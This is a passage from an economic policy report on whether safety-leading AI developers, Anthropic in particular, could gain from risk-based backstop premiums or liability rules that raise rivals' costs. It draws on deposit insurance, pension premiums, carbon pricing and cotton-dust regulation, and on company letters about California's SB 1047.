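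Suppose risk-based premiums would save a developer $100 million a year for five years, and a campaign would raise the chance of getting them by 10 percentage points. The campaign would be worth up to $50 million to the developer, which is a realistic budget. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First Action, a political committee, while pressing Congress for rules on AI, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). But that money supports a much broader agenda than any premium formula, and a campaign that looked like an attack on competitors could damage the rest of that agenda.

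### What else the same effort could buy

Rasmusen and Zupan compared the favors an established company could request from the government. In their main example, the company has a monopoly and earns a profit of 8 until ten potential competitors appear. If the government does nothing, competition reduces that profit to zero. A subsidy of 1 per unit for every firm doesn't help, because competition forces firms to pass the whole subsidy on to customers. A rule that costs the newcomers 1 per unit leaves the established company with 3.5, and a rule that keeps them out preserves the full 8.

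A subsidized flat premium is less attractive to a company because its rivals share the subsidy. But a natural monopolist, which has no reason to fear entry, would prefer it. Rasmusen and Zupan count the Price-Anderson Act's limit on nuclear liability as such a subsidy. Vipra and Korinek thought in 2023 that the market for the most capable models tended toward natural monopoly, but several companies now compete in it, so a leader still has rivals to worry about.

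A liability cap is harder to compare because its value depends on who now pays for accidents. Suppose the leader has enough assets for courts to make it pay its full expected loss of 2 per unit. The fringe's expected loss is 8, but its members expect to pay only 0.5 because they have few assets. The table shows what the leader could request, using the same market as before. Premiums replace liability, and a cap removes it entirely. The uniform rules add 3.5 to the fringe's costs but nothing to the leader's, because the leader already complies.

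| Request | Cost per unit (fringe / leader) | Leader's gain | Fringe's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based premiums | 8 / 2 | 188 | 128 | 60 |
| Liability cap | 0 / 0 | 86 | 16 | 70 |
| Subsidized flat premium | 1 / 1 | 61 | 22 | 39 |
| Uniform rules the leader already meets | 4 / 2 | 86 | 64 | 22 |

If the safety leader can win just by threatening to spend on lobbying, it does best by asking for risk-based premiums. If it has to spend as much as its rivals would lose, it does slightly better with a liability cap, because they would lose little and it could spend less. Even the safest developer could therefore prefer the cap to premiums that reward its safety.

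A liability cap leaves accident victims or taxpayers with the losses above it, and Treasury Secretary Bessent has already spoken against liability exemptions. Uniform rules benefit the safety-leading developer as much as the cap does. Rivals would resist them more, but regulators find them easier to run, and safety advocates could support them publicly.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle is best known for arguing that many regulations are backed both by people who support them on moral grounds and by people who profit from them. In his example, Baptists campaigned for laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they objected to drinking. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the same laws because the laws shut down their competitors. *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) adds that lasting social regulation needs both groups, since neither moral appeals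 nor campaign contributions are enough alone. The Baptists also watch for violations, so the bootleggers don't have to.

The bootleggers' influence is clearest in a law's details. The 1977 Clean Air Act amendments required expensive scrubbers on all new coal-fired power plants, even those that burned low-sulfur coal. Most environmental groups were pleased. So were eastern producers of high-sulfur coal, because the rule removed much of the advantage of cleaner western coal. Yandle's other warning signs include stricter standards for new plants than for existing ones. A backstop would do the same if it charged new developers a harsh default premium that established ones never had to pay.

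For risk-based premiums, the Baptists would be groups worried about AI catastrophes, and the bootlegger would be a developer that expected a low rate. The moral case might have to change with the administration. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), which applies Yandle's theory to several administrations, finds that the winning arguments differ greatly between them. Under the current one, "taxpayers should not subsidize reckless labs" would probably work better than a warning about extinction.

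Yandle could not think of a firm that had lobbied for a tax on its own emissions, and thought firms preferred technical standards that they already met. This counts against the prediction, because a risk-based premium resembles an emissions tax more than a technical standard. A safety-leading developer might therefore ask the government to make the developer's safety practices compulsory instead of asking for premiums. The objection is weaker if Congress is going to charge developers anyway, because the developer is then choosing between two charges.

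The theory also depends on Baptists who will cooperate. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates attacked it as too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought the company's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. A developer could expect the same groups to check whether a premium formula favored that developer.

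### How AI companies usually influence policy

Most research on AI lobbying finds that companies try to weaken rules. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 policy experts in early 2024, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. The experts most often mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems and solutions officials consider), which came up in 15 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and influence through academic research in 10.

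Only three experts discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One thought that companies were not yet interested in regulatory barriers because they had not succeeded commercially. That reason no longer holds for Anthropic, whose annualized revenue had reached $65 billion by August 2026. Another thought barriers were irrelevant when a training run cost billions. But a former congressional staffer described a strategy close to raising rivals' costs, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law so that competitors have to match them while it spends almost nothing.

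*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) identified 249 instances of corporate influence in 100 news articles. The most common justification, which appeared in 16 of them, was that regulation stifles innovation. The study does not measure how often companies succeed, and 25 of the articles came from a set the researchers had collected for its relevance to the subject. Still, both studies suggest that a developer asking for stricter treatment of its industry would be unusual. Neither examined how companies choose between two ways of dividing a charge.

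### The accusation against Anthropic

On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. He repeated the charge in August 2026, arguing that Anthropic wanted rules that only it could easily follow, and that these rules would eliminate start-ups and open-source models.

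Earle reports that some members of Congress also suspect AI companies of using safety to shut out competitors, and quotes James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors". In *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News, Erick Erickson writes that the federal agency regulating airlines approved no new trunk carriers in 40 years. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that more regulation would probably entrench Anthropic.

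A week after Sacks's first accusation, Anthropic's chief executive replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53, the California law that makes large developers publish their safety protocols, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei also said that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic customers, so harming them would make no sense, and that the company preferred a single federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. In August 2026 he went further, saying that Anthropic tries hard to design proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026).

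The exemption is good evidence against the claim that Anthropic wanted SB 53 to crush small companies. The point about customers is weaker, because Anthropic could want start-ups that build products on Claude to thrive and still want competing start-ups that train their own frontier models to fail. Neither point applies to larger rivals such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, which would account for most of the gain from a risk-based premium.

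People who allege capture have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies and investors whose accusations serve their own interests. Their paper defines capture as policy that harms the public and results from industry influence. By that definition, a rule that helps the public is not capture, even if the company behind it wanted only to profit.

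### How to tell the motives apart

A premium that charges developers for the danger they create could both prevent disasters and raise a safer developer's profit, so a developer's support for it is poor evidence of motive. Suppose companies that care only about safety and companies that care only about profit would each back the premium 80 percent of the time. An observer would then learn nothing about a company's motive from its support. Choices where the two motives lead to different behavior are better evidence.

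One such choice is whether to accept duties that burden the company itself. To count, a duty has to require something the company doesn't already do or burden it more than its rivals. A possible example is a Massachusetts Senate proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, which has divided Anthropic from other big technology companies, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

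Even a firm that makes a real sacrifice may be acting strategically. Salop and colleagues showed that a dominant firm seeking a rule its smaller rivals oppose can sometimes gain by permanently raising its own costs. Higher costs commit it to charging higher prices, so the rivals expect to lose less from the rule and spend less on fighting it.

A company's willingness to exempt small rivals is also evidence of its motive, if the exemption reduces its own gain. In the leader-and-fringe example, exempting a tenth of the fringe's supply reduces the leader's gain of 102 by about 21. A company that wanted only to burden its rivals would give that up only to win votes. But if the exempt companies take none of its customers, the company loses nothing by exempting them. How it would treat a well-funded newcomer with a competitive model is therefore better evidence of its motive than how it treats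 a small business.

A company that wants to raise its rivals' costs should also prefer charges that raise their marginal cost, such as per-unit premiums. A company concerned about safety might prefer the same charges, because danger often grows with use. Its position on re-rating would be better evidence of its motive. A leader loses its gain if its rivals become as safe as it is, so a leader seeking an advantage would want slow reviews and criteria that its rivals can't meet. A leader that wanted fewer disasters would want its rivals to earn lower premiums quickly, and might help them do it.

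The company's motives would be easiest to judge when its own rating was at risk, for instance after a serious incident or a critical audit. If it cared mainly about profit, it would probably start asking for flat premiums or new criteria. If it kept supporting the scheme while expecting to pay more, that would be strong evidence that it cared about safety, though it might only be avoiding an embarrassing reversal or expecting its rating to recover. A sincere company might also challenge a rating because it was wrong, so its objections would need to be judged on their merits.

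Draft bills, letters to legislators and the positions of trade associations are usually better evidence of this lobbying than public statements, because they contain the details that decide who pays. Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A developer with efficient methods could endorse risk-based premiums in a speech while its lobbyists asked for a formula based on raw compute.

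## Other industries where lower-risk firms could gain from differentiated charges

Several industries have faced a charge or rule that cost some firms much more than their competitors. Their history shows whether the firms with lower costs asked for that difference and what they seem to have wanted from it. Deposit insurance and pension insurance are the closest parallels to an AI backstop because in both, the government collects premiums to cover losses. Carbon pricing and workplace safety offer better evidence on whether firms support rules to burden their rivals.

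### Banks that did not want to pay for other banks

Between 1886 and 1933, members of Congress introduced 150 bills to insure bank deposits nationally. According to *The Origins of Federal Deposit Insurance* (Calomiris and White, 1994), all of them would have charged every bank the same premium, so sound banks would have subsidized shaky ones.

To find out who wanted national deposit insurance, Calomiris and White compared the states whose representatives wrote the bills for it with the other states. In the 1920s, about 4.2 percent of state-chartered banks failed each year in the first group and 2.0 percent in the second. Eight states had set up their own deposit insurance before 1920, and all eight schemes collapsed. Representatives from those eight states wrote 55 of the 95 national bills introduced between 1907 and 1931.

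Support for deposit insurance also faded where banks became safer. The early sponsors of deposit insurance bills came from Ohio, New York, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Banks in those states then began to open branches, which spread their risks, and the number of offices run by branching banks rose from 56 in 1900 to 1,534 in 1930. As branching grew, the four states' representatives stopped introducing bills, and most did not return to the subject until the Depression.

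When Congress seriously considered deposit insurance in 1933, strong banks objected to subsidizing weaker ones. The president of the American Bankers Association said the plan would transfer money from big banks, which held most of the deposits, to small state-chartered banks, which caused most of the losses. The big-city banks also objected that premiums ignored each bank's risk. A safety-leading AI developer could make nearly the same two complaints about a flat premium.

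But the banks used these arguments to attack deposit insurance itself. The association urged its members to telegraph President Roosevelt and ask for a veto, and after he signed the law it asked for a delay. Opponents of insurance wanted fewer and larger banks with more branches rather than a better premium formula. This fits the earlier calculation that a low-risk firm can prefer no backstop to a flat premium, and it suggests that such a firm may not ask for a risk-based premium instead.

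The strong banks lost, and the 1935 law charged each insured bank one-twelfth of 1 percent of all its deposits, though the insurance covered only the first $5,000 of each depositor's money. For example, a city bank with $100 million in deposits, of which $30 million was insured, would have paid about $83,000. A country bank with $1 million in deposits, of which $900,000 was insured, would have paid about $830. The city bank would have paid three times as much per insured dollar, even before allowing for its lower chance of failure.

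The city banks mainly wanted relief from the subsidy, though more branching would also have let them take business from small banks. Small single-office banks were at least as clearly trying to hold back competitors. They wanted protection from larger rivals with branches, and members of Congress debated deposit insurance as a way to preserve them, according to the Cato Institute's *Federal Deposit Insurance*. Riskier firms can therefore also use a flat premium against their competitors.

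A firm may refuse a subsidy if the conditions are too burdensome. Many small rural banks opposed deposit insurance while it required them to join the Federal Reserve, because complying with the Fed's rules would have cost them more than the subsidy was worth. They dropped their opposition after the bill's sponsors opened the scheme to non-members. Open-weight developers might react the same way to a low premium that came with restrictions on publishing weights.

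In 2010, small banks wanted a differentiated charge. The Dodd-Frank Act told the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation to base its assessments on total assets minus tangible equity instead of domestic deposits. Large banks rely less on domestic deposits for funding, so the new base shifted costs to them when it took effect in April 2011. The Independent Community Bankers of America had lobbied for the change. Banks with under $10 billion in assets had been paying roughly 30 percent of all assessments while holding roughly 20 percent of the industry's assets, and the change reduced their share of assessments to about 20 percent.

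The small banks won by changing the exposure base, not by being safer, since most of the banks that failed in those years were small. They called the change fair, and it did relieve them of a charge that was out of proportion to their size. Because the total to be collected stayed about the same, it also raised costs for the large banks they competed with, so their support for the change doesn't show which effect they cared about more.

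### Pension premiums that ignored bankruptcy risk

The Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, a federal agency, pays workers' pensions when a company fails and its pension plan has too little money. Until 1988, every employer with an insured plan paid the same premium for each participant. Eight of the 1,350 underfunded plans that had ended since 1975 accounted for two-thirds of the value of all claims, according to the Congressional Budget Office, and the steel industry accounted for about 80 percent.

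Congress responded in 1987 by adding a variable premium based on each plan's shortfall, the amount by which its assets fell below the benefits that workers had earned. These are the rates listed by the agency (PBGC):

| Plan years beginning | Flat premium per participant | Variable premium per $1,000 of shortfall | Cap on variable premium per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974–1977 | $1.00 | none | none |
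| 1978–1985 | $2.60 | none | none |
| 1986–1987 | $8.50 | none | none |
| 1988–1990 | $16.00 | $6 | $34 |
| 1991–June 1994 | $19.00 | $9 | $53 |

The cap took effect at a shortfall of about $5,700 per participant. A plan $20,000 short per participant would have owed $120 for each without the cap but paid $34. Including the flat part, the worst-funded plan in the country paid $50 per participant and the best-funded paid $16. Ippolito (1989), in *The economics of pension insurance*, concluded that the cap was too low for premiums to follow exposure and that in some cases the subsidy was still over 80 percent.

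The premium also didn't account for how likely a sponsor was to go bankrupt, which is the risk rate in the terms used earlier. Congress based the premium on the plan's shortfall, which measures exposure, or what the agency would lose if the sponsor went bankrupt. Two plans that were each $2,000 short per participant both paid $28, even if one sponsor was highly profitable and the other was close to bankruptcy.

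Many sponsors had well-funded plans and stood to gain from the variable premium. The average plan went from 85 percent funded in 1977 to 129 percent in 1987, according to EBRI's *The effects of underfunded defined benefit pension plans on plan retirees*. These sponsors gained only in relative terms, because the flat premium nearly doubled when the variable premium was introduced. Without the variable premium, the flat premium would have had to rise further to raise the same revenue.

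Steel companies and other sponsors with large shortfalls had the opposite interest, and the cap was worth most to them. It is harder to show that sponsors lobbied along these lines when Congress debated the change, for example at the Senate Finance Committee (1987) hearing that May. Many well-funded sponsors probably had too little money at stake to bother. If a quarter of all participants were in plans that paid the full $34, the variable premium would raise an average of $8.50 per participant. A fully funded employer with 10,000 participants would then save $85,000 a year compared with a flat premium that raised the same total, barely enough to cover the cost of a lobbyist.

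Most well-funded sponsors were unlikely to be motivated by harm to rivals, because an airline or a bank gained no customers when a steelmaker's premium rose. Only sponsors in the same industry could have gained that way, so any support from well-funded sponsors came mostly from a wish to reduce the cross-subsidy.

Later disputes were partly about how to calculate the shortfall. In 2005 the Bush administration proposed raising premiums and making more employers pay the variable one. ERIC (2005), a trade group for large employers, testified in favor of a permanent interest rate, based on corporate bonds, for valuing pensions, but objected to how the administration would construct it. It argued that uncertainty about the rate was causing companies to freeze their plans. The rate also affects the premium. A pension payment of $100 due in 20 years counts as a liability of about $38 at 5 percent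 interest and $31 at 6 percent. A plan with $31 set aside for that payment is $7 short at the lower rate and almost fully funded at the higher one.

A reported shortfall can also be badly out of date. Bethlehem Steel's plan was nearly fully funded in 1999 according to its tax filings, so a premium based on them would have been small. Three years later the plan ended at an estimated cost to the agency of $3.7 billion, according to the federal audit report *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation*. Share prices and interest rates had both fallen, which increased the shortfall as the company was failing.

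According to October Three's *Fundamentals of PBGC Premiums*, Congress began to phase out the cap in 1994 but brought one back for 2013. The law that did so was the first of three within four years to raise premiums. By 2014 the flat premium had reached $49 and the variable rate $14 per $1,000. Whatever well-funded sponsors had gained from the variable premium, they were paying three times the flat premium of 1988. Policymakers were still asking for a premium that better reflected each plan's potential cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proposals to Change Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation’s (PBGC) Premium Structure*.

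### Companies that supported a price on carbon

The best evidence that firms back costly rules because their rivals will pay more comes from climate policy. *The Enemy of My Enemy* (Kennard 2020) studies the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and required companies to hold tradable permits for their emissions. The House passed the bill in June 2009, but it stalled in the Senate.

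Kennard starts from a Cournot model with two firms. Regulation raises both firms' cost per unit, but by different amounts. If α measures the size of the market, a firm's profit is

(α − 2 × own added cost + rival's added cost)² ÷ 9.

A firm gains from regulation only if its own added cost is less than half its rival's. If α is 100, each firm earns about 1,111 without regulation. If regulation adds 2 to one firm's unit cost and 6 to the other's, the first firm earns 1,156. If it adds 4 and 6, the first firm earns 1,067 and would rather have no regulation.

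The firm with the higher cost has more at stake in this model. When the rule adds a cost of 2 for the cleaner firm and 6 for the dirtier one, the cleaner firm gains 45 and the dirtier one loses 211, so the rule would fail if money alone decided the outcome. It can still pass because the policymaker in Kennard's model also has a view about the right level of regulation and weighs it against campaign contributions.

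Kennard tested the argument in several ways, mainly by combining data on which firms lobbied for the bill with estimates of their costs. The estimates were based on location, because the bill would have made coal-fired electricity more expensive. Firms whose competitors faced high costs were significantly more likely to lobby for the bill. This test is more direct than most because it links a firm's position to its competitors' costs as well as its own.

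The other tests are weaker but support the same conclusion. In nearly every sector, executives at some Fortune 500 companies gave only to Democrats on the House committee handling the bill, while executives at other companies gave only to Republicans. Because the committee split along party lines over the bill, donations are a usable sign of support, but executives have many other reasons to prefer a party. Kennard also compared manufacturers' share prices in the ten days after the House vote with a forecast based on the weeks before it. Returns were lower than forecast on average, but in many industries a minority of firms did better than forecast. Investors apparently expected a few firms to gain from the bill, though that doesn't show that those firms had lobbied.

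Aluminum producers, for example, split over the bill. Alcoa, which got nearly 70 percent of its smelting power from long-term hydroelectric contracts, was among the bill's most vocal supporters. Its competitor Noranda, which ran a single smelter on power from a utility that burned almost nothing but coal, lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico.

Alcoa is an imperfect example of raising rivals' costs, however. Kennard notes that an exchange in London sets the price of aluminum and that producers can't pass their costs on. If so, burdening Noranda would not have raised the price Alcoa received. Alcoa might still have won some of Noranda's customers, or it might have had other reasons. Other researchers have found that some firms support emissions trading because they expect to receive more free permits than they need and to sell the rest.

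The electricity company Xcel is a better example. In 2004 it opposed a Colorado rule requiring utilities to use more renewable energy, but voters approved it. Xcel then found that the rule hurt its biggest competitors, which ran older gas plants, much more than it hurt Xcel. It gained market share, and in 2007 it joined a successful campaign for a stricter rule. Its motive does seem to have been an advantage over rivals, since its own costs had given it no reason to ask for more regulation.

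Later research has raised a problem for Kennard's theory. Corporate support for climate policy has grown fast, while differences in firms' costs of cutting emissions change slowly, so something else must also be driving that support. Directors who sit on several companies' boards may be spreading ideas between them. Another possible cause is policy itself, which can change a firm's business until it sincerely wants more regulation. These explanations can add to Kennard's, but they make it risky to predict a company's position from its relative costs alone.

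By 2009 several companies were asking for a price on their own emissions, which weakens Yandle's objection that firms don't lobby for such charges. But free emissions permits are easier to support than a tax, and a full-cost premium has no equivalent of a free permit.

### Textile mills and cotton dust

Workers who breathe cotton dust can develop byssinosis, a lung disease. Textile industry trade groups at first denied that the disease existed, according to Public Citizen's *Five Rules That Save Workers' Lives*. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited dust levels in textile mills. Cotton textile companies were among those who challenged the standard, but they lost in the appeals court, where Judge Bazelon decided the case, and again in the Supreme Court in 1981. The Supreme Court's ruling left serious doubt about basing such standards on cost-benefit analysis,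 according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1981).

Economists then asked whether the mills had benefited from the rule they opposed. Maloney and McCormick (1982) argued in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation* that regulation can raise prices by more than it raises some firms' costs. They looked at monthly share returns for 14 textile firms over twelve months and found that shares of both cotton and synthetic-fiber users did better than the overall market would predict.

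*The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards* (Hughes, Magat and Ricks, 1986) found the opposite. It examined daily stock returns around 17 events in the rule's history. No single event moved share prices significantly, but together they suggested that investors expected the industry to lose or, at best, be unaffected. The best estimate was that cotton firms lost about 23 percent of their market value, and larger cotton firms had no advantage over smaller ones.

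The different methods probably explain much of the disagreement. A monthly return reflects more unrelated news, such as changes in cotton prices or imports, than a daily return does. Suppose such news typically moves one textile share by 10 percent in a month. The average for 14 shares would still move by almost 3 percent if the news were different for each firm, and by more if it affected the whole industry.

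Following the rule through 17 events also captures losses that investors expected before it took effect. Suppose the rule would reduce a firm's value from 100 to 80, and investors thought it had a 75 percent chance of surviving in court. The share price would already have fallen to 85. When the court upheld the rule, the price would drop by only about 6 percent, and a study of that event alone would miss most of the loss. Investors' earlier expectations could not turn a loss into a gain, but they would leave a small effect that other news could easily outweigh. The later study is more convincing for these reasons, although its plausible results range from almost no loss to a large one.

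*Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation* (Feroz, Haag and Raab, 1995) took a third approach, using company accounts to measure how efficiently textile and clothing firms turned assets and costs into revenue between 1974 and 1991. The surviving firms became more efficient after 1981, and large firms did better than small ones. In textiles, the number of small firms in the data fell by 43 percent and the number of large firms by 24 percent.

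Those figures are consistent with the rule pushing out small competitors, but the evidence is weak. In clothing, large and small firms disappeared at about the same rate. Imports were rising throughout the period, and Feroz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not validly use standard statistical tests to compare the periods before and after the rule. They also point out that mills complied by buying modern, more productive equipment, so a mill could gain from the rule even if its rivals were not harmed.

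Even if some mills profited from the rule, the industry had lobbied against it, so the case is not an example of firms seeking to burden their competitors. By 1985, however, the rule had turned out much cheaper than expected, and large firms appeared to have a vested interest in keeping it (Viscusi 1985, *Cotton dust regulation*). They had already paid for the equipment, while a new competitor would still have to buy it.

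### What carries over to AI

The most obvious difference between banking and frontier AI is the number of firms. The United States had about 30,000 banks in 1920, so one sound bank paid only a tiny part of the cost of any other bank's failure and gained little by acting alone. Frontier AI developers are more like the banks of Indiana, Ohio and Iowa before the Civil War. In each of those states, about 30 banks insured one another and had broad powers to regulate themselves. They had a strong incentive to watch each other and suffered almost no losses. Schemes in New York, Vermont and Michigan had many members and limited each member's liability, and all three were insolvent by the 1840s.

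A handful of AI developers would therefore have much more reason than the banks of 1933 to care about each other's premiums. Unlike most pension sponsors, they also compete for the same customers, so harming rivals is a more plausible motive for them than in either insurance case. In this respect, AI is more like the aluminum or electricity industry. But energy makes up about 20 percent of the cost of producing aluminum, whereas a backstop premium might be less than 1 percent of a large developer's revenue, which would barely affect a rival.

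AI developers would have much less evidence to draw on. The bankers of 1933 could point to eight failed state schemes, and their association published a detailed statistical study of them. Pension officials had records of more than a thousand failed plans. A power company can calculate its emissions from the fuel it burns. A safety-leading developer that complained of subsidizing its rivals would have almost no losses to cite and could not be sure of its own advantage. Xcel learned only after the Colorado rule was in force that its competitors would pay more.

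Good evidence also didn't ensure that premiums followed risk. Congress knew that a few steel companies had caused most pension losses, and it still chose a capped charge on shortfalls. A steep risk-based premium for AI would probably be harder to pass, because the data are much poorer and a few powerful companies could resist it. A compromise like the pension one, with a flat charge plus a small variable part, seems more likely. It would give a safer developer only a fraction of the gain in the earlier examples.

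A disaster might change the politics, but not necessarily in the safer developer's favor. Calomiris and White argue that the bank failures of the early 1930s turned deposit insurance from a private fight between groups of bankers into a public cause. Many people blamed the big-city banks for the Depression, so those banks' objection to the cross-subsidy, though sound, had little influence. A leading AI lab could meet the same hostility, especially if the public saw little difference between it and the lab that caused the disaster. But it would have an advantage if the riskiest developer were a giant that nobody wanted to subsidize, since the risky banks of 1933 were mostly small and local, and the public sympathized with their depositors.

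Xcel and the large textile firms opposed rules at first, then came to favor them once they had complied and their competitors still faced the cost. A developer with strong safety practices may likewise do little to create a risk-based premium, then, after receiving a good rating, defend it against repeal or ask for a steeper one.

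## What developers did on SB 1047 and SB 53

The California legislature passed two bills on frontier AI, SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025. Both imposed the same duties on every developer above a threshold, however careful, and neither set a premium. They are therefore closer to uniform rules that a safety leader already meets than to a risk-based premium. But uniform duties can cost some companies more than others. Several companies put their objections and requests in writing.

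### What SB 1047 would have cost different developers

SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million of computing power to train. The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before training such a model, follow it and publish a redacted copy. The developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which meant roughly mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. From 2026, it would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year.

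Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had protocols of this kind in mid-2024, so they had done much of the work. A company without one would have had to build a testing program first, and a late entrant would have had to pay for it before its model earned any revenue. However, the $100 million threshold exempted most start-ups.

SB 1047 would have burdened open-weight developers more than closed ones. A developer's safety protocol would have had to cover modifications people might make to a model after release, including removing its safeguards. A closed developer could have relied on its safeguards in testing, but an open-weight developer would in effect have had to show that its model was acceptably safe without them.

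SB 1047 was more lenient about copies of a model outside the developer's control. The requirements to be able to shut down a model and to report incidents applied only to copies the developer controlled. Anyone who retrained a covered model took on a developer's duties if the retraining used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. Below either threshold, only the original developer had those duties. People can remove a model's safeguards for far less than $10 million, so the changes most likely to make a model dangerous would not have made anyone else responsible.

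The state could fine a developer up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offense, if a violation led to harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The maximum first fine would have been $10 million for a model with a computing cost of $100 million, and $100 million for one with a computing cost of $1 billion. Like a premium charged on compute, the maximum fine rose with the model's computing cost, regardless of how careless the developer was.

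Liability for damage came closer to a risk-based charge, because a developer more likely to cause a disaster could expect to pay more in damages. The two developers in the earlier example had 1-in-1,000 and 3-in-1,000 yearly chances of causing a $20 billion loss, so their risk-based premiums were $20 million and $60 million. If courts always held them liable but each had only $5 billion in assets to pay with, their expected damages would be $5 million and $15 million a year. The riskier developer would still expect to pay three times as much, but the safer one's advantage would shrink from $40 million to $10 million.

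Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He could have raised the same objection to a compute-based premium.

### Anthropic's two letters

On July 23, 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly's appropriations committee that it did not support SB 1047 as written, but would if legislators made all of its proposed amendments. It did not commit to supporting the bill if they made only some of them.

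Its main request was for weaker enforcement. Under the bill as it then stood, the state could sue a developer whose protocol fell short of the required standard even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic wanted companies to decide what went into their protocols. Courts would then consider the quality of the protocol if a catastrophe happened. Legislators accepted about half of the main requests:

| Anthropic's request in July | Result |
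|---|---|
| Before any harm, act only on missing or ignored protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Legislators narrowed enforcement, but the attorney general could still seek court orders in advance |
| Count the quality of the protocol in deciding liability | Accepted |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Accepted, but some of its powers went to another state agency |
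| Drop uniform pricing for computing power and AI models | Absent from the Legislature's summary of the final bill |
| Drop identity checks on large buyers of cloud computing | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Rejected |
| Narrow the whistleblower protections | Rejected |

On August 21, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had asked for. The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs but was not certain, and it did not ask the governor to sign. It called the burden feasible for companies like itself, and complained that some competitors had no protocol while others were vague about theirs.

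A company that mainly wanted to burden its rivals should have asked for strict enforcement of standards it already met. Anthropic instead justified its request by saying that nobody yet knew which safety practices worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting its own protocol, and they still found many ambiguities during the first product launch under it. An agency that had never built a frontier model might require the wrong things. The argument is respectable, but it also suggests a selfish motive, because if Anthropic found its own protocol hard to apply, a state lawyer might have decided that the company had broken it.

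Safety groups were disappointed. *California's AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry* (Lovely, 2024) links the letter to the $6 billion that Anthropic had taken from Google and Amazon, and quotes an Anthropic executive admitting that corporate incentives, including Anthropic's own, were badly distorted. Investors may have made Anthropic more cautious, but Google evidently didn't dictate Anthropic's position, since Google opposed the bill outright.

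The liability request fits the theory of raising rivals' costs better. If courts cleared a developer with a good protocol half the time, the safer developer's expected damages in the example above would fall from $5 million to $2.5 million, while the riskier one's would stay at $15 million. Anthropic was asking for less enforcement against all developers before a disaster and, after one, a damages rule that favored developers with good protocols.

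However, liability does little to raise a rival's costs if the rival doesn't believe in the danger. Anthropic presented this as an advantage, because honest skeptics could choose not to guard against risks they thought imaginary and would be liable if they were wrong. If the riskier developer believed that its chance of causing the disaster was 3 in 100,000, it would put its expected cost at $150,000, not $15 million, and would hardly change its prices. A compulsory premium would cost it the same whatever it believed, so a company that wanted to burden skeptical rivals would do better with a premium than with liability.

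Anthropic came close to that idea in August, when it listed regulating insurance among several ways to make safety plans effective, along with stronger liability and private regulators. It did not say what the regulation would involve. But in July it had objected to officials judging safety practices before any harm occurred, which an agency setting risk-based premiums would have to do. That objection may have been temporary, since Anthropic also said that more prescriptive rules could make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established. The first two of those years ended in August 2026.

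Two smaller requests affected competition more directly. One concerned the uniform pricing provision, which would probably have helped small developers because they can't negotiate the discounts on computing power that large buyers get. Anthropic said the provision had nothing to do with catastrophes and might have unintended effects on the market.

Anthropic also wanted retraining to count as creating a new model, with a new responsible developer, only if it cost at least $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. For a $100 million model, this matches the final bill's $10 million threshold, but for a $1 billion model, Anthropic's threshold would have been $100 million. If another company had spent $50 million retraining the larger model, the final bill could have made that company responsible, while Anthropic's version would have left the duties with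 the original developer. Anthropic's version would have been worse for open-weight developers such as Meta, though Anthropic said it aimed to spare smaller companies and that its liability wording allowed for shared fault.

### The opponents, and Elon Musk

OpenAI (2024) sent a letter opposing SB 1047 on the same day that Anthropic wrote to Newsom. The two companies had similar protocols and sold similar closed models, so the bill would probably have cost them similar amounts, yet they came to different conclusions.

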